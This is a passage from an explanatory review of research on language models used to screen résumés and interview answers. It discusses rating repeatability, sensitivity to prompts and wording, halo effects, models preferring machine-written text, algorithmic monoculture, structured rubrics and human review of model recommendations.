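Averaging five runs raises repeatability from 0.34 to 0.72 (1.70 ÷ 2.36), and validity in the example from 0.23 to 0.34. Interviewing every candidate five times would be impractical, but four more requests to a model cost little. But averaging does not reduce systematic error. If a model always gives long answers an extra point, the average includes that extra point.

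### What ten good answers can show

The audit used only ten answers, one for each question, all from a popular collection of interview advice with more than 8,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. The answers were therefore probably closer in quality than those of real applicants. This lowers repeatability for much the same reason that range restriction lowers validity. When candidates barely differ, even small random changes make up much of the variation in their scores.

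The repeatability statistic can be misleading. GPT-5.4 mini's repeatability is low mainly because it rated nearly all ten answers the same. Even in its worst run, it gave identical ratings every time in 60% of the repeated tests, and the audit elsewhere describes it as the most stable model. If the answers' average ratings had a standard deviation of half a point, the same amount of random variation would give it a repeatability of nearly 0.9. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a more serious problem, because its ratings in its worst run were identical in only 10% of the repeated tests.

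Models' ratings are more repeatable when candidates differ more. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had nine models each score 500 pairings of a real CV with a real job description four times on a ten-point scale. Half the CVs matched the job closely and half moderately. For every model, the standard deviation between runs averaged 0.50 points or less, while the two groups' scores differed by 2.25 points on average. These figures imply a repeatability above 0.8 for a typical model.

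An employer's first screening of a mixed pool of applicants resembles Pagan and colleagues' test, while choosing among similar finalists is closer to the audit. A model can be consistent enough to remove clearly unsuitable applicants and still rank the finalists partly by chance.

Older models also gave inconsistent ratings. *Can Large Language Models Assess Personality from Asynchronous Video Interviews?* (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate 685 people's answers in simulated video interviews, and found "insufficient test-retest reliability". In the 2026 audit, reliability ranged from 0.74 to 0.85 for the most expensive models and from 0.16 to 0.66 for the cheapest, so an employer that uses a cheap model to screen many applications may have to average the ratings from several runs.

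### Ratings that bunch together

Human raters often avoid the ends of a scale or give nearly everyone a good mark. In the audit, 77.2% of all ratings were "Leaning Hire", 14.0% were "Leaning No Hire", 8.4% were "Hire" and 0.4% were "Strong Hire". No model chose "No Hire". The audit calls this scale collapse and calculates that the five-point scale worked like one with two points.

That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. If ten answers are all fairly good, an accurate rater should give most of them similar ratings and none of them the lowest. A proper test would include poor and outstanding answers and check whether the models used the rest of the scale. The prompt also listed the five ratings without describing what would earn each one.

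The audit makes a similar mistake in reporting that identical answers received ratings two points apart depending on the question. The answers were different, and one may have been better. Most models rated the answer to "Tell me about yourself" as "Leaning No Hire", while Gemini 3 Flash nearly always rated the answer about handling a question one can't answer as "Hire". Isolating the effect of the question would have required rating the same answer under two questions.

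Its evidence that models differ in severity is stronger, because all the models rated the same answers. The most expensive models gave an average rating of 2.67 and the cheapest gave 2.98. GPT-5.4 Pro rated the answers about conflict and tough feedback "Leaning No Hire" every time, while GPT-5.4 mini rated them "Leaning Hire" every time. Without human ratings of the same answers, nobody can tell which model was right. But switching models halfway through a recruitment round may change the pass mark for later applicants, and a vendor could make the switch without telling the employer.

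Models also disagreed about which answers were better. The rankings by two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro, correlated at only 0.31, while those by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correlated at 0.87. These correlations come from ten answers of similar quality, so a few small differences in ranking could change them a lot. In Pagan and colleagues' more varied pool, the average correlation between two models' rankings of candidates was 0.91 to 0.92.

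### One résumé, two employers

In *Signal or Noise?* (Varshney and Ganuthula, 2025), Claude, GPT, Gemini and three recruitment experts each rated ten copies of the same résumé for a junior product manager job, scoring each copy out of 100. The researchers then added a description of the employer, either a multinational software company or a startup.

| Model | Job description only | With multinational | With startup |
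|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 69.4 | 66.5 | 73.3 |
| GPT | 50.5 | 76.1 | 77.8 |
| Gemini | 72.8 | 76.7 | 73.6 |

GPT's average rating rose by about 26 points when the prompt described either company. The startup and multinational descriptions had nearly the same effect, so GPT doesn't seem to have been judging fit with a particular kind of company, which could be a sensible reason for a recruiter to rate a candidate differently. If the employer's pass mark were 70, the candidate would fail without a company description and pass with either one.

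A change that raises everyone's score equally wouldn't affect their ranking. The danger is greatest when an employer uses a fixed pass mark or compares applicants scored with different prompts. In another test with ten different résumés, the researchers cut the job description to its essentials, and GPT's average score rose from 64.3 to 82.9. The shorter description gave candidates fewer requirements to miss, so the higher scores may have been reasonable, but they would still let more people reach a fixed pass mark.

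The human experts disagreed about as much as the models did. With only the job description, their average scores for the single résumé were 42.5, 60.0 and 62.5, a range of 20 points, compared with 22 points among the models. One expert gave every candidate zero in some of the later tests, possibly from fatigue. The study had only three experts, one of whom may have stopped trying, so it can't establish whether people or models are more consistent in general. Each model also received all ten résumés in a single chat, so its ten scores weren't independent.

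### The same qualifications in different words

A fair screen should give the same result when a résumé changes in wording but not in substance. Chen and Xiao (2026) tested this in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*. They invented 102 candidates, with two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified for each of 17 occupations.

They then wrote each candidate's résumé in five forms. The original used bullet points. One variant added redundant phrases, another turned the bullets into paragraphs, a third polished the prose in the style of an AI writing tool, and the last imitated the jumbled text that software produces when it extracts words from a badly formatted file. An automatic check removed versions that had lost required facts or gained a relevant skill.

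Six small open models scored every résumé separately. Chen and Xiao compared the scores of each pair of candidates for the same occupation, first with the original résumés and then with both résumés in one of the new forms. When one candidate in a pair was better than the other, they checked whether the better candidate scored higher. They call the share of these pairs in which that happened "validity", though it involves no data on job performance.

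| Method | Better candidate scored higher | Comparisons that changed with presentation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1% | 29.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.4% | 41.4% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 61.1% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.5% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.1% | 28.5% |
| Keyword matching (BM25) | 48.8% | 4.0% |
| Keyword matching (TF–IDF) | 47.6% | 5.2% |

The most accurate model still changed its decision in nearly 30% of comparisons. Keyword matching was far more stable because the rewritten résumés kept most of the relevant phrases, but it was worse at finding the better candidate.

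The reversal rates overstate the harm. Chen and Xiao count a change between a tie and a slight preference as a reversal, and a fifth of the pairs were of equally qualified candidates, for whom a tie is the right answer. Even if all of those comparisons had changed, they would explain only about 20 percentage points of the reversal rate. The other 8 to 25 points, depending on the model, must come from pairs in which one candidate was better. Some of these changes may have corrected an earlier mistake. Chen and Xiao also report no control in which the models scored the same text twice, so part of the instability may be ordinary variation between runs.

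The models had between 2 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is very small by current standards. Leading models probably react less to wording, but the study doesn't show how much less. For Qwen2.5, jumbled text caused the most changes (47%), followed by AI-style polish (40%). An employer can reduce jumbled text without changing models by asking applicants to type their details into a form instead of uploading a file.

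Koizumi, Dhingra and Hasan (2026), in *The Unbearable Darkness Of Being (In The Job Market)*, found a similar effect with 72 students' real résumés. They had a DeepSeek model tailor each résumé to an advertisement for a job the student wanted, and three other small models rated both versions from 1 to 5. Most ratings rose and a few fell. Two of the models gave nearly all the tailored résumés a 4 or 5, including many whose originals they had rated 3 or lower.

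Tailoring a résumé can bring relevant experience to the top of the page, so a reader who then rates it higher hasn't necessarily made an error. But the students' experience didn't change, so rises this large suggest that the first rating, the second or both measured that experience poorly.

Agreement among the three models was only 0.112 for the original résumés and fell to 0.024 after tailoring, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Part of the fall is probably another effect of a narrow range, because when nearly all ratings are 4s and 5s, there are few differences between résumés for the models to agree on.

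### One impression behind several scores

An employer may ask a model for separate scores on teamwork, communication and leadership. If the model shows a halo effect, as human raters do, the three scores may be little more informative than one.

In *The Construct Validity of Automated Written Interview Competency Assessments*, 117 people answered 12 questions designed to reveal collaboration, communication, leadership and critical thinking. As a control, they also answered a neutral question that wasn't meant to measure any of these. A language model scored the answers on an 11-point scale. The scores for the 12 questions correlated substantially with one another and with the score for the neutral question, so something other than the four competencies must have influenced all the scores.

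That influence may not be a halo in the strict sense. Nisbett and Wilson could identify one because their lecturer's accent was the same in both films. In the written interviews, people who wrote fluently or put in more effort may have done so in every answer, including the neutral one. A model that rewards fluency would then score all their answers higher, even if it were given each answer on its own. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by improving one answer and testing whether the scores for the candidate's other, unchanged answers rose.

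When the researchers statistically removed the neutral score from the others, the remaining differences formed three groups, one for collaboration, one for critical thinking, and one for communication and leadership together. The critical thinking scores were mainly related to verbal reasoning, and the collaboration scores to conscientiousness, as one might hope. The model's scores therefore reflected some real differences between competencies as well as the general impression.

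The overlap between HireVue's scores for different competencies suggests that training a model on careful human ratings doesn't remove the halo effect. The model may even learn the effect from those ratings if the human raters showed it.

An employer can easily use the neutral question too. If the score on that question predicts the leadership score almost as well as the other leadership answers do, the leadership score is mostly measuring something else. It might still predict job performance, since writing well is useful in many jobs, but the employer should not tell a candidate or a manager that it measures leadership.

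Models also form a flattering general impression of applicants' personalities. Koizumi and colleagues had their three models rate each student as high or low on five personality traits, and compared the ratings with the students' answers to a standard questionnaire. The models were right between 44% and 63% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B rated all 72 students as highly conscientious and emotionally stable.

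Human recruiters are also bad at this, partly because applicants don't use résumés to describe their anxieties. Recruiters' guesses affect their ratings of candidates, but Koizumi and colleagues didn't test whether the same is true of the models. Employers have little reason to ask models for these guesses anyway.

### A preference for text written by models

For a language model, the nearest equivalent of an interviewer's preference for similar people is a preference for text that resembles its own.

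In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were in wide use. They removed the short summary at the top of each résumé and had several models write a new one from the rest. A model then saw its own summary and a human's summary of the same person, in random order, and picked the stronger.

After statistical controls for features of the writing such as length, tone and vocabulary, the five larger models preferred their own summaries to human-written ones by 67 to 82 percentage points. This is the difference between the probabilities of choosing each summary, so GPT-4o, at 82 points, chose its own about 91% of the time and the human's about 9%. Smaller models had weaker preferences, and the smallest had none.

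Models might write better summaries, and controls for measurable features can't rule this out entirely. Xu and colleagues therefore asked 18 people to judge some of the pairs. The three models in this check, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, tended to choose their own summary even when people thought the human-written one was better. The preference was weaker but still present when the model had only polished the applicant's own summary.

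To estimate the effect on hiring, the researchers simulated shortlists for 24 occupations. Each pool had five human-written résumés and the same five with a summary written by the evaluating model, and four of the ten were shortlisted for interviews. Candidates with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting.

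The preference seems to be mostly for machine-written text in general rather than for a model's own. When GPT-4o compared its summaries with DeepSeek-V3's, it favoured DeepSeek's. Llama 3.3 70B had little preference for its own text over the other two models' text. Only DeepSeek-V3 consistently favoured its own text, by 12 to 15.5 percentage points after controls, and the researchers did not clearly find this preference when they used human judgments as the standard.

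#### Much smaller effects with a full application

Pagan and colleagues compared many more models and found much smaller effects. The study used only cover letters written by models. Eleven models each wrote a letter for each of 500 pairings of a candidate and a job, and nine of those models scored the letters, both alone and with the CV.

When the evaluating models saw only the letter, the model that wrote it raised or lowered the average score by up to about half a point on the ten-point scale. Letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 0.45 points, and letters by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, lost 0.53. When the evaluating models also saw the CV, the largest average gain fell to 0.12. With the CV included, DeepSeek V4 Flash had the strongest preference for its own letters, at 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had none. For comparison, when the models scored CVs alone, closely matched candidates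 scored 2.25 points higher than moderately matched ones.

The researchers also constructed a worst case for each job, in which all 25 of the better candidates used the least favoured writing model and all 25 of the weaker ones used a highly favoured one. This pushed about 1.8 of the better candidates out of the top half, in addition to the roughly two who fell out even when everyone used the same model. In a real applicant pool, strong and weak candidates would use a mixture of tools, so the typical effect should be smaller.

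The studies conflict less than their main results appear to. Xu and colleagues forced a choice between two descriptions of the same person and hid the rest of the résumé, so even a slight preference for one style could decide almost every pair. A score shows how strong the preference is, and a 0.2-point advantage matters only when candidates are nearly tied. The 2025 study also used older models. But only that study compared human and machine writing, so the small effects in the 2026 study don't rule out a disadvantage for people who write their own applications. Pagan and colleagues expect these applicants to face a larger disadvantage.

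Xu and colleagues attribute the preference to models' ability to recognise their own text. Pagan and colleagues' results favour a simpler explanation. The evaluating models most strongly rewarded letters that were close in meaning to the job advertisement, and they also preferred readable letters. Once the researchers accounted for such features, which model had written a letter explained almost nothing more about its rating.

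An applicant can copy a favoured style far more easily than a shared background, so the advantage may shrink as more people use the same tools. Even then, employers would lose information about applicants. According to Pagan and colleagues, *Making Talk Cheap* found that employers on a freelancing platform hired high-ability workers 19% less often once AI had made written applications uninformative.

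#### Two remedies

Xu and colleagues told the models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the summary. This reduced the preference from 79 to 30 percentage points for Llama 3.3 70B, but only from 82 to 61 for GPT-4o and from 72 to 60 for DeepSeek-V3.

Their second remedy was a majority vote between the main model and two very small ones with little or no preference, which reduced all three figures to between 23 and 30 points. The method may be less useful than this drop suggests. Replacing the two small models with coin tosses would have cut GPT-4o's preference from 82 points to 41, because random votes weaken the effect of all the main model's judgments, including good ones. Xu and colleagues don't report whether the panel could still recognise a stronger candidate, which an employer would need to check before using the method. Removing the free-text summary before scoring might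 be a safer way to reduce the preference.

### The same rejection everywhere

Suppose a recruiter has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a good candidate. If ten recruiters at ten companies make independent mistakes, the chance that all of them reject her is about 6 in a million. If all ten companies instead use one model with the same 30% error rate and the same instructions, and its mistakes are perfectly repeatable, the chance is 30%. Consistency is usually good in a screen, but here it means that if one company wrongly rejects a candidate, the other nine do too.

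Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers an algorithmic monoculture. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines a real case involving the company pymetrics. Its algorithms, which were not language models, scored applicants on how they played online games. The data cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

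The system recommended against 42% of applications for the average position. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% received a negative recommendation for all ten. If the decisions had been independent and made at the average rate, about 0.02% would have. The difference arose partly because 42 of the models screened applicants for more than one company. The platform also stored each applicant's game results and reused them for any application within the next 330 days, so one poor performance could affect many applications.

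Comparing the models with independent decisions is not a strict enough test, though. If some people are less suited to the jobs they apply for, even excellent recruiters who never consult one another will tend to reject the same ones. Bommasani and colleagues address this by simulating what would have happened if everyone had applied for every position, and find that every applicant would have received a recommendation from at least one model. This does not show that the ten rejections were mistakes, because the study did not measure how well the game scores predicted job performance.

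Bommasani and colleagues also examined an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, every employer rejected an applicant about as often as would be expected if employers decided independently. They conclude that the algorithms created a different pattern. But researchers had invented the applicants, so employers probably had fewer real differences in suitability to agree on. The comparison supports the idea of shared errors but doesn't show how many of the shared rejections were errors.

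#### The case for a shared algorithm

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that people who worry about exclusion confuse being rejected with being unemployed. Suppose 90 companies each have one vacancy and use the same ranking of 100 candidates. The first company hires the top candidate, the second hires the next one, and so on, leaving ten people without a job. If each company used its own ranking, ten people would still be left without a job, though not necessarily the same ten.

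They add that a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to find and correct, because outcomes depend directly on one ranking. When 90 rankings interact, the cause of a bad outcome is harder to trace.

The argument about numbers is sound if the number of jobs is fixed and companies keep going down the list until they fill them. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that real employers may instead compete for the same few people and leave posts empty. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) studies whether companies can do better by taking their competitors' choices into account. If every company interviews only the top scorers, each applicant gets the same answer everywhere. Even if the argument about numbers holds, a person at the bottom of a shared ranking because of a formatting error will stay there until the ranking changes.

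Hedden and Raghavan concede a stronger objection, that employers who share one algorithm have less information. Algorithms of similar quality make different mistakes, so several together contain more information than any one of them, much as averaging several interviewers' ratings is better than relying on one interviewer. A shared algorithm also tends to favour familiar kinds of candidates, so employers learn less about unusual ones. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* describes earlier theoretical work by Kleinberg and Raghavan in which companies that share an algorithm can hire weaker applicants than companies that use separate, less accurate methods. Combining many algorithms into one shared score would solve this in principle, but Hedden and Raghavan are unsure that it is practical.

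#### How far this applies to language models

The evidence that different language models reject the same candidates is indirect. Pagan and colleagues tested nine models from four companies and found that they ranked candidates in nearly the same order. Employers that choose different models may therefore still reject many of the same people. Models also share some mistakes. Castleman and colleagues found that 13% of errors were common to more than half of their models.

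Several things make agreement between models less of a concern. Pagan and colleagues gave every model the same instructions, whereas employers write their own prompts and job descriptions, and GPT's 26-point jump shows how much such differences can matter. Random variation between runs also gives a rejected applicant a better chance at the next company, but it makes decisions less accurate at every company. High agreement is also a good thing when the models agree on the right people.

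Researchers would need to follow applicants across employers to find out how often employers that use the same model wrongly reject the same people. They would need to see how applicants the model rejected perform when an employer hires them anyway.

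## Does structured scoring improve a language model's decisions, and does a recruiter's review?

An employer who asks a model to score a résumé out of 100 specifies only the scale. The score doesn't show which facts raised or lowered it, or by how much. A recruiter's overall impression has the same problem, and the obvious remedy is to add structure, which improves people's decisions.

Researchers who use language models to grade other models' answers face the same problem. Malaquias et al. (2026) argue in *Prosa* that asking for a single score forces a model to merge many dimensions into one number, which makes the result harder to reproduce and hides the reasons for it. They instead ask the model for a yes-or-no verdict on one criterion at a time, then calculate a score out of 100 from the share of criteria met.

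A structured résumé screen would work in a similar way. The employer defines a few dimensions from an analysis of the job and describes what earns each rating. The model rates each dimension separately and cites the lines of the résumé that support the rating. A formula with weights set in advance then combines the ratings:

total = weight 1 × rating 1 + weight 2 × rating 2 + …

This last step is mechanical combination, and the total can only be as good as the ratings and weights. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, warns that splitting a judgment into parts isn't always an improvement.

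### Six ways to ask about the same résumé

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) compared six answer formats. They took 14 job descriptions from the Indian labour market, in information technology, law, medicine, healthcare operations and education, and had GPT-5.6 sort the contents of each into required and preferred qualifications. Following the method of Castleman and colleagues, they then generated a baseline résumé for each job with all the required qualifications and none of the preferred ones. Each baseline had 14 variants, of which seven left out one, two or three required qualifications and seven added one, two or three preferred ones. Including the baselines, there were 210 résumés. For a backend software engineer, one variant omitted experience with SQL databases and another added Docker, a tool for packaging software.

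Fifteen experts compared baselines with variants that differed in one qualification, and about 80% of their 186 judgments matched the intended order. The form highlighted the edited text, so most of the other 20% were probably disagreements about whether the change mattered rather than oversights. A model that treats the two versions as equal may therefore sometimes be correct.

Four open-weight models, which anyone can download, judged the résumés in these formats:

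- shortlist or reject
- a rating from 1 to 5
- a score from 0 to 100
- a rubric, in which the model marks each qualification as present, absent or unclear
- a choice between two résumés, with ties allowed
- a ranking of four résumés

Each model judged each résumé 20 times at its lowest randomness setting. For the first three formats, the table shows the percentage of the 14 jobs for which a model's average judgment fell after the résumé lost one or three required qualifications.

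| Model | Pass or fail: one missing | Three missing | 1–5 rating: one missing | Three missing | 0–100 score: one missing | Three missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71 | 79 | 79 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50 | 86 | 93 | 100 | 79 | 100 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 7 | 36 | 64 | 71 | 86 | 93 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 | 14 | 43 | 71 | 79 | 100 |

Scores from 0 to 100 were best overall at detecting changes to the résumés, and pass-or-fail answers were worst. For the backend engineer job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the résumé lost three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 when it gained three preferred ones. The model still shortlisted every version every time.

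The comparison somewhat favors the 0–100 scale. A drop of a tenth of a point counts as a detection, and random variation alone would lower an average score about half the time, whereas a pass-or-fail answer that stays the same counts as a miss. Still, a shortlist decision should change when a candidate lacks three of the advertised requirements, and for two of the models it usually didn't.

#### Missing requirements

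A model using a rubric can still overlook a missing requirement, even though the rubric has it check each qualification directly. All four models reliably noticed the preferred qualifications that Roy and colleagues had added, but they were much less reliable at noticing missing requirements. DeepSeek-V4-Pro caught 87% of them and MiniMax-M3 only 26%. If a model's errors on different requirements are independent, even an 87% detection rate means it will overlook at least one of three gaps about a third of the time (1 − 0.87³).

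MiniMax-M3's overall score fell in 93% of jobs after three deletions. That figure and the 26% measure different things, but the overall scores evidently reflected gaps that the model's rubric answers missed. Splitting a judgment into parts can therefore lose information. One possible reason is that a model infers skills from related experience, for example that any backend engineer knows SQL.

#### Order effects

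All four models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. The increase was 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the stronger résumé came first, these two models picked it less than half the time, though some of the remaining cases may have been ties. With four résumés, the strongest was most likely to be picked when it came last, and less likely the closer it was to the top.

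*Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of language models' preferences, suggests that models express indifference through order effects. A model that has to choose between two equally good options always picks the first, or always the second, so averaging over both orders gives a tie. The study also found that order effects become rarer as models get larger. Indifference explains Roy and colleagues' results less well, because one résumé was better and the models could have declared a tie. An employer can still run every comparison in both orders and accept a choice only if the model picks the same candidate both times. This soon becomes expensive, since 300 applicants form 44,850 pairs and would need nearly 90,000 comparisons.

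*Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova, 2024) found another weakness in comparisons by the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Like human recruiters, these models were more likely to choose a finalist after the addition of a candidate who was clearly worse than that finalist but not clearly worse than the other.

Scoring candidates one at a time avoids both problems, but the order of information about a single candidate can still matter. *On Psychology of AI* (2025) had models rate candidates from 1 to 5 based on short lists of adjectives. When two candidates had the same adjectives in a different order and received different ratings, the higher rating tended to go to the one whose faults were listed first.

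#### Cut-offs

Roy and colleagues also looked for the score that best separated the résumés each model shortlisted from those it rejected. This cutoff was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra, and 73 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. A candidate with a score of 60 would be above the cutoff for two models and below it for the other two.

Roy and colleagues recommend setting the pass mark through a small pilot for each type of job. A model's own pass-or-fail answers are a poor guide, because a pass mark chosen to match them will be too low if the model shortlists nearly everyone.

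None of these tests shows which format best predicts job performance. (A second study in the same paper found that explicit rules about who may change the screening criteria made the models harder to manipulate.)

### The weights behind a score

Job advertisements rarely state how much each requirement matters, so a model that gives one overall score has to weight them itself. Roy and colleagues estimated these weights by removing a qualification and measuring the change in the model's score. For the backend engineer job, removing SQL lowered the score by about 20 points with GPT-OSS-120B and 4 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Removing experience with automated testing lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score by 4 points and raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 2. The required qualifications had clearly unequal effects in 39 of the 56 combinations of job and model. No employer had chosen these weights, though unequal weights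 may be right.

*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) examined in more detail how much weight one model gives each attribute of a candidate. The five authors work for Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers. They invented 10,800 profiles of web developers in France, one for every combination of attribute values, and paired each profile with 16 project descriptions. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash estimated the probability of hiring three times for each of the 172,800 pairs, on a ten-point scale. Because the attributes varied independently, the average difference in score between two values of an attribute shows how much that attribute affects the score.

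The table shows how the score changed when a profile departed from an ideal one in a single respect.

| Departure from the ideal profile | Change in score |
|---|---|
| One year of experience, when the client wants five | −2.25 |
| No completed projects, ratings or badge on the platform | −1.2 |
| Skills far from those required | −0.7 |
| Daily rate above or below the client's | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| Prefers remote work, when the client requires on-site work | −0.5 |
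| Skills close to those required | −0.3 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |

Some of these weights look questionable. The largest penalty is for too few years of experience, which barely predict job performance. However, the model was asked to estimate how likely the person was to be hired, and real clients may well reject beginners. A low daily rate also reduced the score, and the model's explanations described it as a possible sign of inexperience, although the profile already listed years of experience. A client looking for good value would prefer a low rate.

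The weights also changed when Gemini ranked three profiles instead of scoring them one by one. Skills became by far the most important attribute. Experience and reputation on the platform counted for much less, while education and former employers counted for more.

#### The same method with human judges

Psychologists have long used this method to estimate how much weight people give each factor in a decision, as Dawes did with the admissions committee. The resulting formulas help mainly because they remove the judge's inconsistency.

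Gemini's scores contained little inconsistency for a formula to remove. A weighted sum of the attributes explained 90% of the variation in the scores, so the two correlate at about 0.95 (the square root of 0.90). If the scores had a validity of 0.30 and their departures from the formula were random, the formula's validity would be only about 0.32 (0.30 ÷ 0.95). Gemini would probably be less consistent with real résumés, which vary in far more ways than these profiles. But the result suggests that structure may help models for a different reason than it helps people, perhaps mainly because the employer can see and change the weights.

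Hoffmann and colleagues propose running the same experiment with recruiters. The recruiters would know that the profiles were invented, but they would later receive recommendations of real freelancers based on their ratings, which would give them a reason to answer honestly. There are no human results yet to compare with Gemini's.

The nearest equivalent comes from Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). In one part of their experiment, 460 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants without AI advice. They favoured applicants who were younger or had better interview scores, more education or higher incomes. The task and attributes differed too much from those in Hoffmann and colleagues' study to compare the sizes of the weights.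 Neither study shows whose weights would select better workers.

### One candidate, two procedures

Suppose Marta applies for the customer service manager job. (The numbers in this example are invented.) Her résumé describes nine years in customer service, including four in charge of a team of 12, during which complaints fell by half. It doesn't mention planning staff rotas, which the advertisement requires.

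When prompted for one overall score, the model gives Marta 78, and the pass mark is 70. Suppose 12 of her points come from her years of experience. Without them she would score 66 and fail. The employer can't tell from the 78 how much her experience counted, or whether the omission of rotas from her résumé affected the score. To find out, it would have to change one detail at a time in many résumés and see how the scores change.

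In the structured procedure, the model rates three dimensions from 1 to 5, and candidates need a weighted total of 3.5.

| Dimension | Weight | Correct rating | Rating with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolving complaints | 0.4 | 4 | 4 |
| Leading a team | 0.3 | 4 | 4 |
| Planning rotas | 0.3 | 1 | 4 |
| **Weighted total** | 1.0 | 3.1 | 4.0 |

Marta fails with the correct ratings, but she passes if the model credits her with planning rotas only because most managers do. A recruiter can catch this error more easily than the hidden bonus for experience, because no line in the résumé supports the rating of 4.

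Correct ratings can also lead to a bad decision if the weights are wrong. If a new manager can learn to plan rotas in a week, a weight of 0.3 for that skill is too high. With weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the same ratings add up to 3.7 and Marta passes. The employer needs a job analysis, or data on past workers, to know which weights are better. It should also consider asking Marta about rotas, since she may have planned them for years without thinking to mention it.

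A rubric therefore guarantees neither accurate ratings nor sensible weights. It does make both easier to check.

### Do recruiters catch the model's errors?

Many employers would leave that checking to a recruiter, who knows the job, can reread the résumé, and may notice mistakes that the model repeats. Applicants also prefer that a person decide, though this doesn't show that the person makes better decisions. In the experiment *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), participants were 29 percentage points more likely to choose a hiring process in which AI made suggestions and a person decided than one in which AI decided alone.

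In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people correct biased recommendations. They analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 US residents recruited online. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all four about equally qualified. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, so anyone who avoided him had to pick two people from one group and one from the other.

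Participants first decided without help, then saw recommendations that the researchers had made up to imitate an AI system. Some recommendations were neutral, some were moderately biased (at a level based on tests of real models), and some always favoured one group. These results are for eight high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager.

| Recommendations | Probability of choosing more White candidates |
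|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Neutral | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 9% |

When the recommendations were moderately biased, participants' choices matched them so closely that any difference could be due to chance. When the bias was severe, the recommendations favoured White candidates 100% of the time and participants did so 90% of the time, so review moved the choices only about a fifth of the way towards an even split. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor were strongly influenced by some of them.

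The experiment is weaker evidence against human review than it seems. When candidates are equally good, using a recommendation to break the tie is reasonable, and participants saw too few recommendations to be sure of a pattern. The simulated AI also never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would catch an obvious mistake. Participants did choose the unqualified candidate in 15% of all trials, which the researchers excluded as failures of attention. This hints that people might miss such mistakes, though professional recruiters might do better.

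#### Professionals who ignored the advice

Gaudeul and colleagues did test professionals, and found nearly the opposite problem. Another 951 of their participants received advice from an AI system that used a conventional statistical model rather than a language model. One version used applicants' gender and nationality and the other didn't, and participants knew which version they had. Their pay depended on how well the applicants they chose had done in an earlier task.

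Even when the system graded one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one, and the discriminatory one still shifted their choices towards men and Germans. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the research, concludes that human oversight alone isn't enough to prevent discrimination.

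The two experiments differ in how much information people had besides the recommendation. Wilson and colleagues' candidates were nearly identical apart from race and the recommendation, whereas Gaudeul and colleagues' applicants differed in education, age and interview scores, about which the professionals had their own views. This may explain why the first group followed most of the advice and the second ignored much of it. Neither group was good at telling sound advice from biased advice, a skill that review depends on.

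Suppose a model makes 100 pass-or-fail decisions and gets 20 wrong. A recruiter who reverses one decision in ten at random will correct 2 errors and create 8 new ones, leaving 26. To avoid adding errors overall, the recruiter must be at least four times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one. If the model gets only 5 wrong, the recruiter must be at least 19 times as likely. Review therefore becomes harder to justify on accuracy alone as models improve. The managers who overrode a hiring test in Hoffman and colleagues' study seem not to have been selective enough to meet this standard.

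#### Review with more time and information

The best evidence for review comes from real recruiting. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, a Danish job portal where Kaya works. For each vacancy, a recommendation system (again not a generative language model) listed 100 candidates. Recruiters could use or skip the list, and then searched the database themselves. Names, photos and gender were hidden.

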